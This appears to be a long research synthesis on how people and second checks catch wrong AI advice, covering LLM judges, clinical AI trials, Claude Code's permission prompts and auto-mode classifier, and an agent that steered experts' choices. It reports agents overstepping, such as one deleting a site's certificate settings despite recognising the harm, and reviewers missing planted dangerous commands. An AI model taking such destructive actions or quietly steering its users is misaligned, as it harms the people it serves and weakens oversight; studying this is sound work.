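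On four of Brown and colleagues' five datasets, false claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success, the reverse of what Liu and Gao found. One possible reason is that a static-analysis alarm names a particular operation, so the model can check that operation and refute the alarm. Brown and colleagues told the judge only that some requirements were unmet, which no single observation could disprove. The results from vague trouble tickets fit this explanation. Claims also influenced the judge more when they were attributed to an expert than to an earlier AI judge. It therefore seems wise for an alert to report a measurement, such as "memory at 94% for ten minutes", and to leave out conclusions such as "confirmed memory leak". Neither experiment tested this on operational alerts.

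One remedy is to tell the model to disregard earlier verdicts. When Brown and colleagues tried this on one judge, the share of its correct verdicts that false notes reversed fell from 18% to 5%. But the share of its wrong verdicts that true notes corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. The instruction prevents 13 errors per 100 cases in which the judge is right and the note is wrong, and causes 18 per 100 cases in which the judge is wrong and the note is right. It reduces errors overall only if the first kind of case is at least 1.4 times as common as the second. About a third of the helpful corrections came from better investigation. In most of the others, the judge had simply gone along with a note that happened to be right.

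Liu and Gao had more success with a separate step. One call to the model checked each claim against the code, and the next call received the notes with the refuted claims marked. On 300 new pairs, deepseek-chat detected 66% of flaws when the notes gave false assurances, up from 54%, and did no worse when the notes were true. Another model gained half as much, which could have been chance. An instruction to treat assurances as unverified lost most of its benefit on new code, although it had looked even better at first.

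An agent can also damage correct work in response to a false alert. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tasks that began with correct work, then falsely blamed that work for a fault. The agents could not access the evidence needed to check the claim, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information. The worst model damaged correct work in 60% of runs. In one example, an agent recognised that deleting a security certificate's settings would shut down a site's secure connections, but deleted the settings anyway. The agents did not need approval for each action. A review gate would have given someone the chance to stop the deletion.

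### Counting the wrong recommendations

The invented example of 1,000 cases shows how errors from the rule and the model add up. At the middle threshold, the rule produces 135 alerts, 40 true and 95 false, and misses 10 problems. If the agent wrongly advises action on 40% of the false alerts and gives the wrong remedy for 10% of the true ones, it recommends 38 needless actions and 4 wrong remedies, so 42 of its 135 recommendations are wrong. The 40% is an assumption but lies within the range that Tseng and colleagues measured on healthy networks.

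If the reviewer catches a fraction c of the 42 wrong recommendations, 42 × (1 − c) still take effect. That is about 17 at a catch rate of 60% and about 4 at 90%. The catch rate does not affect the 10 missed problems.

The catch rate also affects which threshold is best. The table applies the same error rates to all three thresholds and adds the missed problems to the wrong recommendations that take effect.

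| Catch rate | Strict threshold | Middle threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31 | 52 | 86 |
| 60% | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| 80% | 22 | 18 | 21 |
| 90% | 21 | 14 | 13 |
| 100% | 20 | 10 | 5 |

If a missed problem and a wrong action do equal harm, the strict threshold is best at catch rates below about 68%, and the loose one only above about 87%. An organisation that loosens its rule to find more problems therefore relies on its reviewers to stop the extra bad advice. The table probably makes the loose threshold look better than it is, because it leaves out alert fatigue.

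### Adding a second rule or a second model

A second software rule can do part of this checking. It can block an action that is not on a permitted list or a dose above a fixed maximum, and it can compare the alert with a different measurement, such as the number of failed customer requests. A rule that reads the same faulty memory sensor again will only confirm the false alert. No fixed rule can judge a diagnosis that its author did not anticipate.

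A second model can consider the whole case, but it may close far more true alerts than the 4 in 40 assumed in the threshold example. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a model that reviewed security alerts and closed those it considered false. It closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included a real attack. At those rates, a second model would reduce the 95 false alerts in the invented example to about 10 but would also close 14 to 21 of the 40 true ones. Missed problems would rise from 10 to between 24 and 31.

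Other systems do much better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted true from false alerts with 98% accuracy on one dataset and 97% on another, although the second contained only five real attacks and the model missed one. Results depend on the procedure as well as the model. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared ways of investigating 1,247 alerts, all using GPT-4.1. The best of five existing approaches missed 40.4% of the attacks, while a redesigned procedure missed 3.1%. Anyone who adds a second model therefore needs to measure how many real problems it wrongly dismisses in their own cases.

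Adding a second check helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose a second model stops half of the 42 wrong recommendations and the reviewer stops 60%. If their misses are independent, about 8 (42 × 0.5 × 0.4) get past both. But if the reviewer would have caught everything the model stops, about 17 get through, the same number as without the model.

Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automated judge tended to err on the same cases, so combining them helped little.

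But the overlap is far from complete. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as checkers and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. A different model is also likely to be a better checker than the one that wrote the recommendation. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models that checked answers about medical images were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves.

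Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found more, but still only 56.7%. Two reviews by the strong outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from that model's ability than from using two different models. A weaker outside model did no better than the original model. Song could not fully verify the stored records of the same-model reviews, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

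Two models can make the same error because they received the same input, and an organisation can prevent this more easily than errors that come from similar training. If both models read the same alert, the same incomplete log and the first model's conclusion, one false statement can mislead both. The second model should have its own access to the underlying records and reach a conclusion before it sees the first model's recommendation. Even then, agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that contradictions between answers can reveal some shared errors, but that two models with the same consistent mistake produce no contradiction to find. An engineer who knows about the nightly backup can spot a mistake that both models make, but only if the case reaches the engineer. If the second model can close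 cases instead of only adding warnings, the engineer loses that chance unless someone also inspects a sample of the closed cases.

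## How often people accept wrong advice: experiments and clinical trials

Researchers need to know which advice is wrong to measure how often reviewers stop it, so most experimenters plant the errors themselves. In a 1998 flight simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots used automation that sometimes failed or raised a false alarm. When one message warned of an engine fire, the pilots shut the engine down even though its other instruments showed nothing wrong.

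This was a commission error, because the pilots had evidence against the warning in front of them. They may also have acted partly out of caution, since an airliner can fly on its remaining engine and an unsure pilot may prefer shutting down a healthy engine to ignoring a real fire. But caution doesn't explain their false memories of cues.

### Radiologists and mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Each radiologist graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested grade for each one, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

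Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. These figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong grade more than half the time.

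These figures may understate how often the radiologists rejected wrong suggestions, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong grade may choose another wrong one. The inexperienced group may therefore have rejected more than 19.8% of them. Some of the drop also reflects the help the radiologists got from correct suggestions. They never graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy.

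In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that no patient's care depended on the grades and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than real systems make. It isn't clear how the high error rate affected the result. Frequent errors may make radiologists more suspicious, in which case they would miss a larger share of the errors in a system that is nearly always right.

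A later study, by Adnan Taib's group at the University of Nottingham, does have an unaided comparison. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI while the researchers tracked their eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, notes that readers looked less often and for less time at the cases containing those cancers. These are omission errors like those of Lyell's medical students, and the eye-tracking suggests that they happen because readers search less. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately chose cases with many AI errors.

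Neither experiment shows that radiologists would do better without AI, because people can follow wrong advice too often and still gain from advice that is usually right. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading.

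### Doctors and wrong advice from a language model

A language model gives reasons for its diagnosis, which a doctor might find easier to question than a bare grade. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of such advice by Ihsan Qazi's group in Lahore. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

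Other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, so they probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the wrong recommendations affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. It was probably larger still for physicians who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training did not prevent physicians' errors. It may have reduced them, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

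That study also had no group working without ChatGPT. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure their accuracy without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. This supports the view that wrong advice makes decisions worse, rather than just failing to improve them.

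The problem seems to persist with a newer model. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of six cases. Physicians who saw accuracy ratings alongside the advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice. Both groups received the errors, so the trial measures the benefit of the ratings, not the harm from the errors. But the gain suggests that physicians who saw only the advice were missing errors they could have caught.

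Experiments also show the opposite mistake, making too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access to it missed most of the improvement it could have given them. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed right answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

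### What clinicians did with AI Consult's bad advice

The researchers in these experiments deliberately inserted frequent errors. Agweyu and colleagues instead examined errors that a model made on its own in real consultations. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which checks each visit as the clinician fills in the record. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 responses with red alerts and rated 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate.

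Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the 1,000 responses, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. A flow diagram in the paper breaks down these decisions by the quality of the advice.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

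Clinicians ignored unsafe advice almost twice as often as safe advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but they followed both in full equally often. How many unsafe responses they stopped depends on what the 16 who partly followed unsafe advice did. Clinicians stopped 33 of the 42 unsafe responses (79%) if all 16 left out the harmful part, and 17 (40%) if none did. With only 42 cases, the true rate for the lower figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 55%.

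In absolute numbers, under-reliance was the larger problem. Clinicians ignored 206 safe responses and followed 25 unsafe ones fully or in part. Most of the advice was sound, so they had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified, but this figure probably overstates how often clinicians were wrong to depart from the advice. The panel approved 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, but only 86 of the 573 to follow it partly and 18 of the 232 to ignore it. It disapproved of 15 full acceptances, which is also the number of neutral and unsafe responses that clinicians followed fully. This may be a coincidence, since the diagram doesn't show whether they are the same cases, but more likely the panel judged each decision largely by whether the clinician had followed advice that the panel itself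 considered good. The clinicians had the patient in the room, and some may have had good reasons that the panel could not see, such as a patient who could not pay for a test.

The effect on patients was small or absent. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the range of uncertainty was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues made the trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

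Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the panel was also more likely to rate their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. There was still no clear benefit for patients, possibly because clinicians ignored or only partly followed so much of the advice. Penda gave them no extra incentive to follow it during the trial. Another possible reason is that most primary care patients recover with or without better advice, which leaves few failures to prevent.

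### Health workers who could not tell good advice from bad

At Penda, the panel assessed the model's advice after the consultation. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a physician instead examined each patient in person. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model, and revised the plan. A physician then saw the patient without knowing the health worker's plans or the model's comments, wrote a separate plan, and treated the patient.

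The model recommended 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these were helpful, meaning they would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. Another 35% were unhelpful, meaning they would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. The health workers had learned in training that the model could be wrong and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with. They followed 34% of the recommendations. The table uses Abaluck and colleagues' counts to separate the helpful recommendations from the unhelpful ones.

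| What the model wanted to change | Helpful changes followed | Unhelpful changes followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

Overall, the health workers were barely more likely to follow a helpful recommendation than an unhelpful one. They were better at telling the two apart for prescriptions and advice for the patient. The overall result does not show this because many of the helpful recommendations concerned the history and examination, which health workers seldom changed whether the recommendation was helpful or not. For laboratory tests, they could barely tell helpful recommendations from unhelpful ones.

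The health workers didn't notice the problem. They reported that the model had made an error in 0.5% of visits and had helped them provide better care in 95%. Reporting an error required a written explanation, which may have discouraged them from doing so. The physicians who had examined the patients, however, saw little or no improvement in the revised plans.

Health workers could also misapply correct advice. In one case, the model's advice was to start malaria treatment only after a positive test. The health worker removed the test from the plan but kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria and received care from the physician.

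The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, since two competent people may treat the same patient differently. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the recommendations and decide which ones the health workers had followed. The health workers knew their plans would not affect the patient, so they may have taken less care than usual. These weaknesses make the exact percentages doubtful, but they don't obviously explain why the health workers followed helpful and unhelpful test recommendations at such similar rates.

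### A trial that found no sign of copying

Tao, Zhou and colleagues looked for over-reliance in a different way in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026). They tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report with a likely diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used PreA on their own than for those who had not used it.

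If specialists copied from the reports, their notes might look different from notes about patients who had not used PreA. Tao and colleagues therefore tried to train a program to tell the two kinds of notes apart. It did little better than guessing, by a margin consistent with chance. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not adopt the model's conclusions directly.

The notes are weak evidence about whether specialists copied PreA's report. If PreA and the specialists would usually reach the same conclusion anyway, a specialist who copied the report would write much the same note as one who didn't. PreA's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in under 6%. In the rest, the specialist had written no diagnosis. When both recorded one, they agreed more than 90% of the time, which could come from independent thought or from copying. The specialists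 spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, enough to read a diagnosis but hardly enough to check it.

The trial makes it unlikely that PreA changed the specialists' decisions in any large, systematic way. But it can't show what they would do with a wrong report, because Tao and colleagues did not separate out the cases in which PreA was wrong.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Experience is the best-tested influence on whether people accept wrong advice. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, and there is some related evidence for language models. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. The people a model helps most are therefore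 also likely to need the most protection from its errors. An organisation that uses a model so that junior staff can do senior work should expect them to catch fewer of those errors than senior staff would.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice when unsure. If so, telling reviewers to distrust AI addresses only part of the problem, and a second reviewer who sees the first one's decision may also defer to it.

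People may plausibly accept wrong advice because a run of correct outputs has taught them to trust the system, but these studies don't test this. Dratsch and colleagues gave every radiologist ten correct suggestions first, so they had no group that saw an error at the start. A proper test with a language model would vary how many correct recommendations people see before the first wrong one, which none of these trials did.

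Bainbridge's argument about vigilance implies that people will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become less common. The share of wrong advice was 50% for the Lahore physicians who received errors, 30% in the main part of the mammography study and about 4% among the red alerts reviewed at Penda. But the tasks, the people and the meaning of "wrong" also differed, so comparing the results can't isolate the effect of rarity. The idea that people miss more of the errors when errors are rare remains a conjecture for language models. It matters because newer models tend to make fewer errors, which may leave reviewers less prepared for those that remain.

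*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews of other kinds of automation, which found that automation bias is more common when people must decide quickly. The Lahore physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice, so automation bias can occur without haste. It is unknown whether more time would have helped them, because everyone had the same limit.

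AI helps clearly in cancer screening but unevenly in diagnosis, perhaps because diagnostic advice takes more time and effort to check. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis, suggesting that a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, whereas a doctor can check a proposed diagnosis only by redoing much of the diagnostic reasoning. Liu and colleagues agree with Romeo and Conti that people defer more when advice is harder to check. The Nigerian results fit the hypothesis loosely, since a health worker can more easily judge whether advice to drink more fluids makes sense than whether a patient needs a test for anaemia. But none of these trials gave people the same language-model advice with easier and harder ways to check it.

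Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent, confident wording makes language models especially persuasive, as many writers worry it does. The mammography experiment shows that advice can persuade people without fluent wording, because the radiologists followed a grade that came with no argument. Wording may still add to the effect. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same wrong recommendation in confident and in hesitant language.

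### When each kind of error dominates

Differences in how often the advice was wrong explain much of the apparent disagreement among these studies. Radiologists and the Lahore physicians accepted too much wrong advice, while clinicians in Kenya and the physicians in the GPT-4 trial left good advice unused.

Suppose a share w of the advice is wrong, and people accept a share a of the wrong advice and reject a share r of the right advice. Over-reliance then causes w × a errors per recommendation, and under-reliance causes (1 − w) × r. Over-reliance causes more errors when w is greater than r ÷ (a + r). The table applies this to three of the studies. For the radiologists, every wrong grade after a wrong suggestion counts as an acceptance. For AI Consult, partly followed advice counts as accepted, and the neutral responses are left out.

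| Study | Wrong advice accepted (a) | Right advice rejected (r) | Over-reliance dominates above | Actual share wrong (w) | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 20% | 30% | Over-reliance |
| Mammography, very experienced | 55% | 18% | 25% | 30% | Over-reliance |
| AI Consult, red alerts | 60% | 22% | 27% | 4% | Under-reliance |
| Nigerian clinics | 34% | 63% | 65% | 40% | Under-reliance |

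The clinicians at Penda accepted unsafe advice slightly more often than the very experienced radiologists accepted wrong suggestions. Under-reliance was still the more common error at Penda, because so little of the advice was unsafe. If 30% of it had been unsafe and the clinicians had behaved the same way, over-reliance would have been the more common error. But seeing more unsafe advice might have made them more suspicious, which could have changed a and r.

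At Penda, clinicians ignored about eight safe responses for every unsafe one they followed fully or partly. Over-reliance was therefore the more serious problem only if following an unsafe response did, on average, more than about eight times as much harm as ignoring a safe one. That could be true where a wrong action is irreversible and ignoring good advice only delays the right action.

In Nigeria, as at Penda, health workers who did nothing kept their own plans, so inattention led them to reject the advice. In a review gate with an Approve button, inattention leads to acceptance. None of these trials used such a gate, though studies of people who supervise coding agents come closer. The difference could matter because, by the formula, a reviewer who approves 98% of recommendations, right or wrong, makes more errors of over-reliance than of under-reliance once more than 2% of the recommendations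 are wrong.

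## What reviewers of AI agents let through

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it acts. The developer starts the work instead of a trigger rule, but the permission prompt is a kind of review gate that the clinical trials lacked. A command runs once the developer approves it, even if the developer hasn't read it.

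In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people use this gate, when the company was about to replace most of it. It announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a program called a classifier would check each action in place of the developer and either allow or block it. By late October, Anthropic was extending auto mode to most of its other apps.

### Commands and plans

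Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex, but accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The figure also excludes commands that run without a prompt, which many users have set up by writing rules that allow certain commands in advance.

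Claude Code can also describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic writes in an article on trustworthy agents that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and that they most want to judge the overall strategy.

Several differences could explain the gap. A task may need one plan but dozens of prompts. A developer can judge a plan by comparing it with what they want, but to judge a command they have to know what it will do on that computer, which may take more effort. Rejecting a plan also wastes little, because the agent has not yet done any work. And many of the rejected plans may have been sound, since a developer can reject a plan simply because they changed their mind about what to build. The 39% is good evidence that users pay attention to plans, but it doesn't show how many bad plans they approve.

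### A planted dangerous command

To measure what reviewers miss, Anthropic used prompts that were certainly bad. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The real command didn't change, so approving the prompt did no harm.

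The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers rejected 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
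| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check on auto mode. They rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which means they caught 6 of its 116 misses. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A developer who saw only the few commands that the classifier flagged as doubtful might do better, with fewer prompts to read, but the experiment did not test that.

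The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rejection rate stayed flat. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, the decline in attention to approval requests after many routine ones. However, Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to present the dangerous command. If hasty testers were more likely than careful ones to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop reflects the larger share of hasty testers at that point rather than fatigue.

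Approval fatigue can't be the main problem, though, because even fresh testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. Breaks that kept everyone fresh would have raised the overall catch rate only to that level. Testers saw one dangerous prompt among dozens of harmless ones, and Bainbridge's point about vigilance implies that people will often miss such a rare event. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that nothing they did in a test environment could matter.

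The test setting was artificial, so working developers might catch a larger or smaller share of harmful commands than the testers' 13.6%. They might read more carefully because they could lose their own code, while the testers had nothing at stake. But the testers knew they were being watched, and the commands they saw were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work may look ordinary. To match auto mode, developers would have to catch more than six times the share that the testers caught.

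The comparison also lacks a false rejection rate, because Anthropic does not report how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. The rate matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous commands. The nearest figure comes from one customer, the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but it doesn't show how many of those blocks were right. A false block may do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

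In a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed with the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He also pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

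Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Developers who work on live databases may prefer to approve each command themselves, in which case manual sessions would contain more serious accidents even if the developers reviewed the commands well. The grading model may also have misjudged what users asked for, perhaps more often in one mode than the other.

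Harm rates among flagged sessions could also differ even if the two modes were equally safe, because the safety systems may flag a larger share of sessions in one mode. Suppose that each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which did serious unintended harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report harm as a share of all sessions.

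Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. It designed the experiment and chose which comparisons to publish. These are reasons to want an independent replication, though they seem unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 13.6% versus 89%.

Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. This advice is compatible with the experiment because the experiment tested people clicking through a stream of mostly harmless prompts. An engineer who reviews two important changes a day has more time for each and more reason to expect trouble. But the experiment doesn't show that this kind of review works, so an organisation that relies on it needs to measure its own catch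 rate.

### An agent that took sides by coin flip

Unlike the dangerous commands, many recommendations have no right answer, because competent people could reasonably choose either of two options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) addresses the common assumption that experts who use an agent still make these choices themselves. It summarises a randomised trial that Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*.

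The trial had 50 participants who work in causal inference, the use of data to estimate what effect something had. Each used Claude Code to help analyse data from an invented farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4% to justify the service.

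Each participant had to make four analytical decisions before the final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options.

- Productivity could mean crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs. A farm that grows more by spending more looks better on the first measure.
- The comparison could adjust for differences between farms that used the service and farms that did not, or it could use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. The adjustment works only if the analyst has data on the differences that matter. The other method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the service.
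- The assessment could cover all the cooperative's members or only the farms that had enrolled. Farms that volunteered may benefit more than those that did not.
- The average could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

A coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour for each of these decisions and for the final recommendation. The agent had instructions, hidden from participants, to make the best honest case for that option without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

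On the four analytical decisions, participants chose their agent's favoured option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have done so 50% of the time, because the coin flips were random. Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four effects to estimate. The p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this large if the agent's position made no difference.

| Registered question | Effect of the agent's position | p-value |
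|---|---|---|
| Did people choose the option the agent favoured on the four analytical decisions? | +72 percentage points | below 0.001 |
| Did they make the final recommendation the agent favoured? | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Did they make a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate? | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Did they abandon a position they had already taken? | +53 points | below 0.001 |

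The 72 points and the 86% describe the same behaviour. If people follow the agent 86% of the time, they choose an option in 86% of cases when the agent recommends it and in 14% when the agent recommends the alternative, a difference of 72 points.

Many participants had no position before the agent gave its own. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press report, notes that the agent spoke first on 77% of the decisions. On 39% of the decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when participants had taken a position and the agent disagreed, they still gave it up 60% of the time. Asking reviewers for their own view before showing them a recommendation may help, but won't stop all deference.

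The effects on the final recommendation are less certain. With only 50 participants, the 17-point estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to roughly 35 points, and the 23-point estimate is even less precise. The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly through the analytical decisions. If the service mainly helps large farms, for example, giving those farms more weight raises the estimated benefit and may push it over the board's threshold. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation.

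A reviewer who sees only the end of an agent's work gets a recommendation after the agent has already chosen which measurements to use and which comparison to make. Those choices largely determine the recommendation, and a reviewer who checks only whether it follows from the analysis may miss them.

### Deference when no answer is wrong

Earlier trials measured over-reliance by counting the errors that participants accepted. In this trial neither option was an error, so choosing crop yield per hectare was acceptable whichever option the agent favoured. The terms "over-reliance", "under-reliance" and "catch rate" don't apply to these decisions, because all three assume a right answer.

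If two methods are equally defensible and the choice between them makes little difference to the result, an analyst can reasonably save time by following the agent. The case for doing so is much weaker when the choice could decide whether the cooperative keeps its advice service, because the board hired an analyst for a considered judgement and in effect got an arbitrary choice.

The participants' explanations would not have alerted the board to the agent's influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory doesn't explain why so few mentioned the agent. Some may have been persuaded by an argument and no longer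 thought of it as the agent's. KIberblick also reports that participants who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

A similar problem is likely when an organisation asks reviewers to give a reason for each approval. If a reviewer copies the agent's reason, the record looks like independent agreement. Checking the analysis for mistakes won't reliably reveal the copying, because the analysis may contain none.

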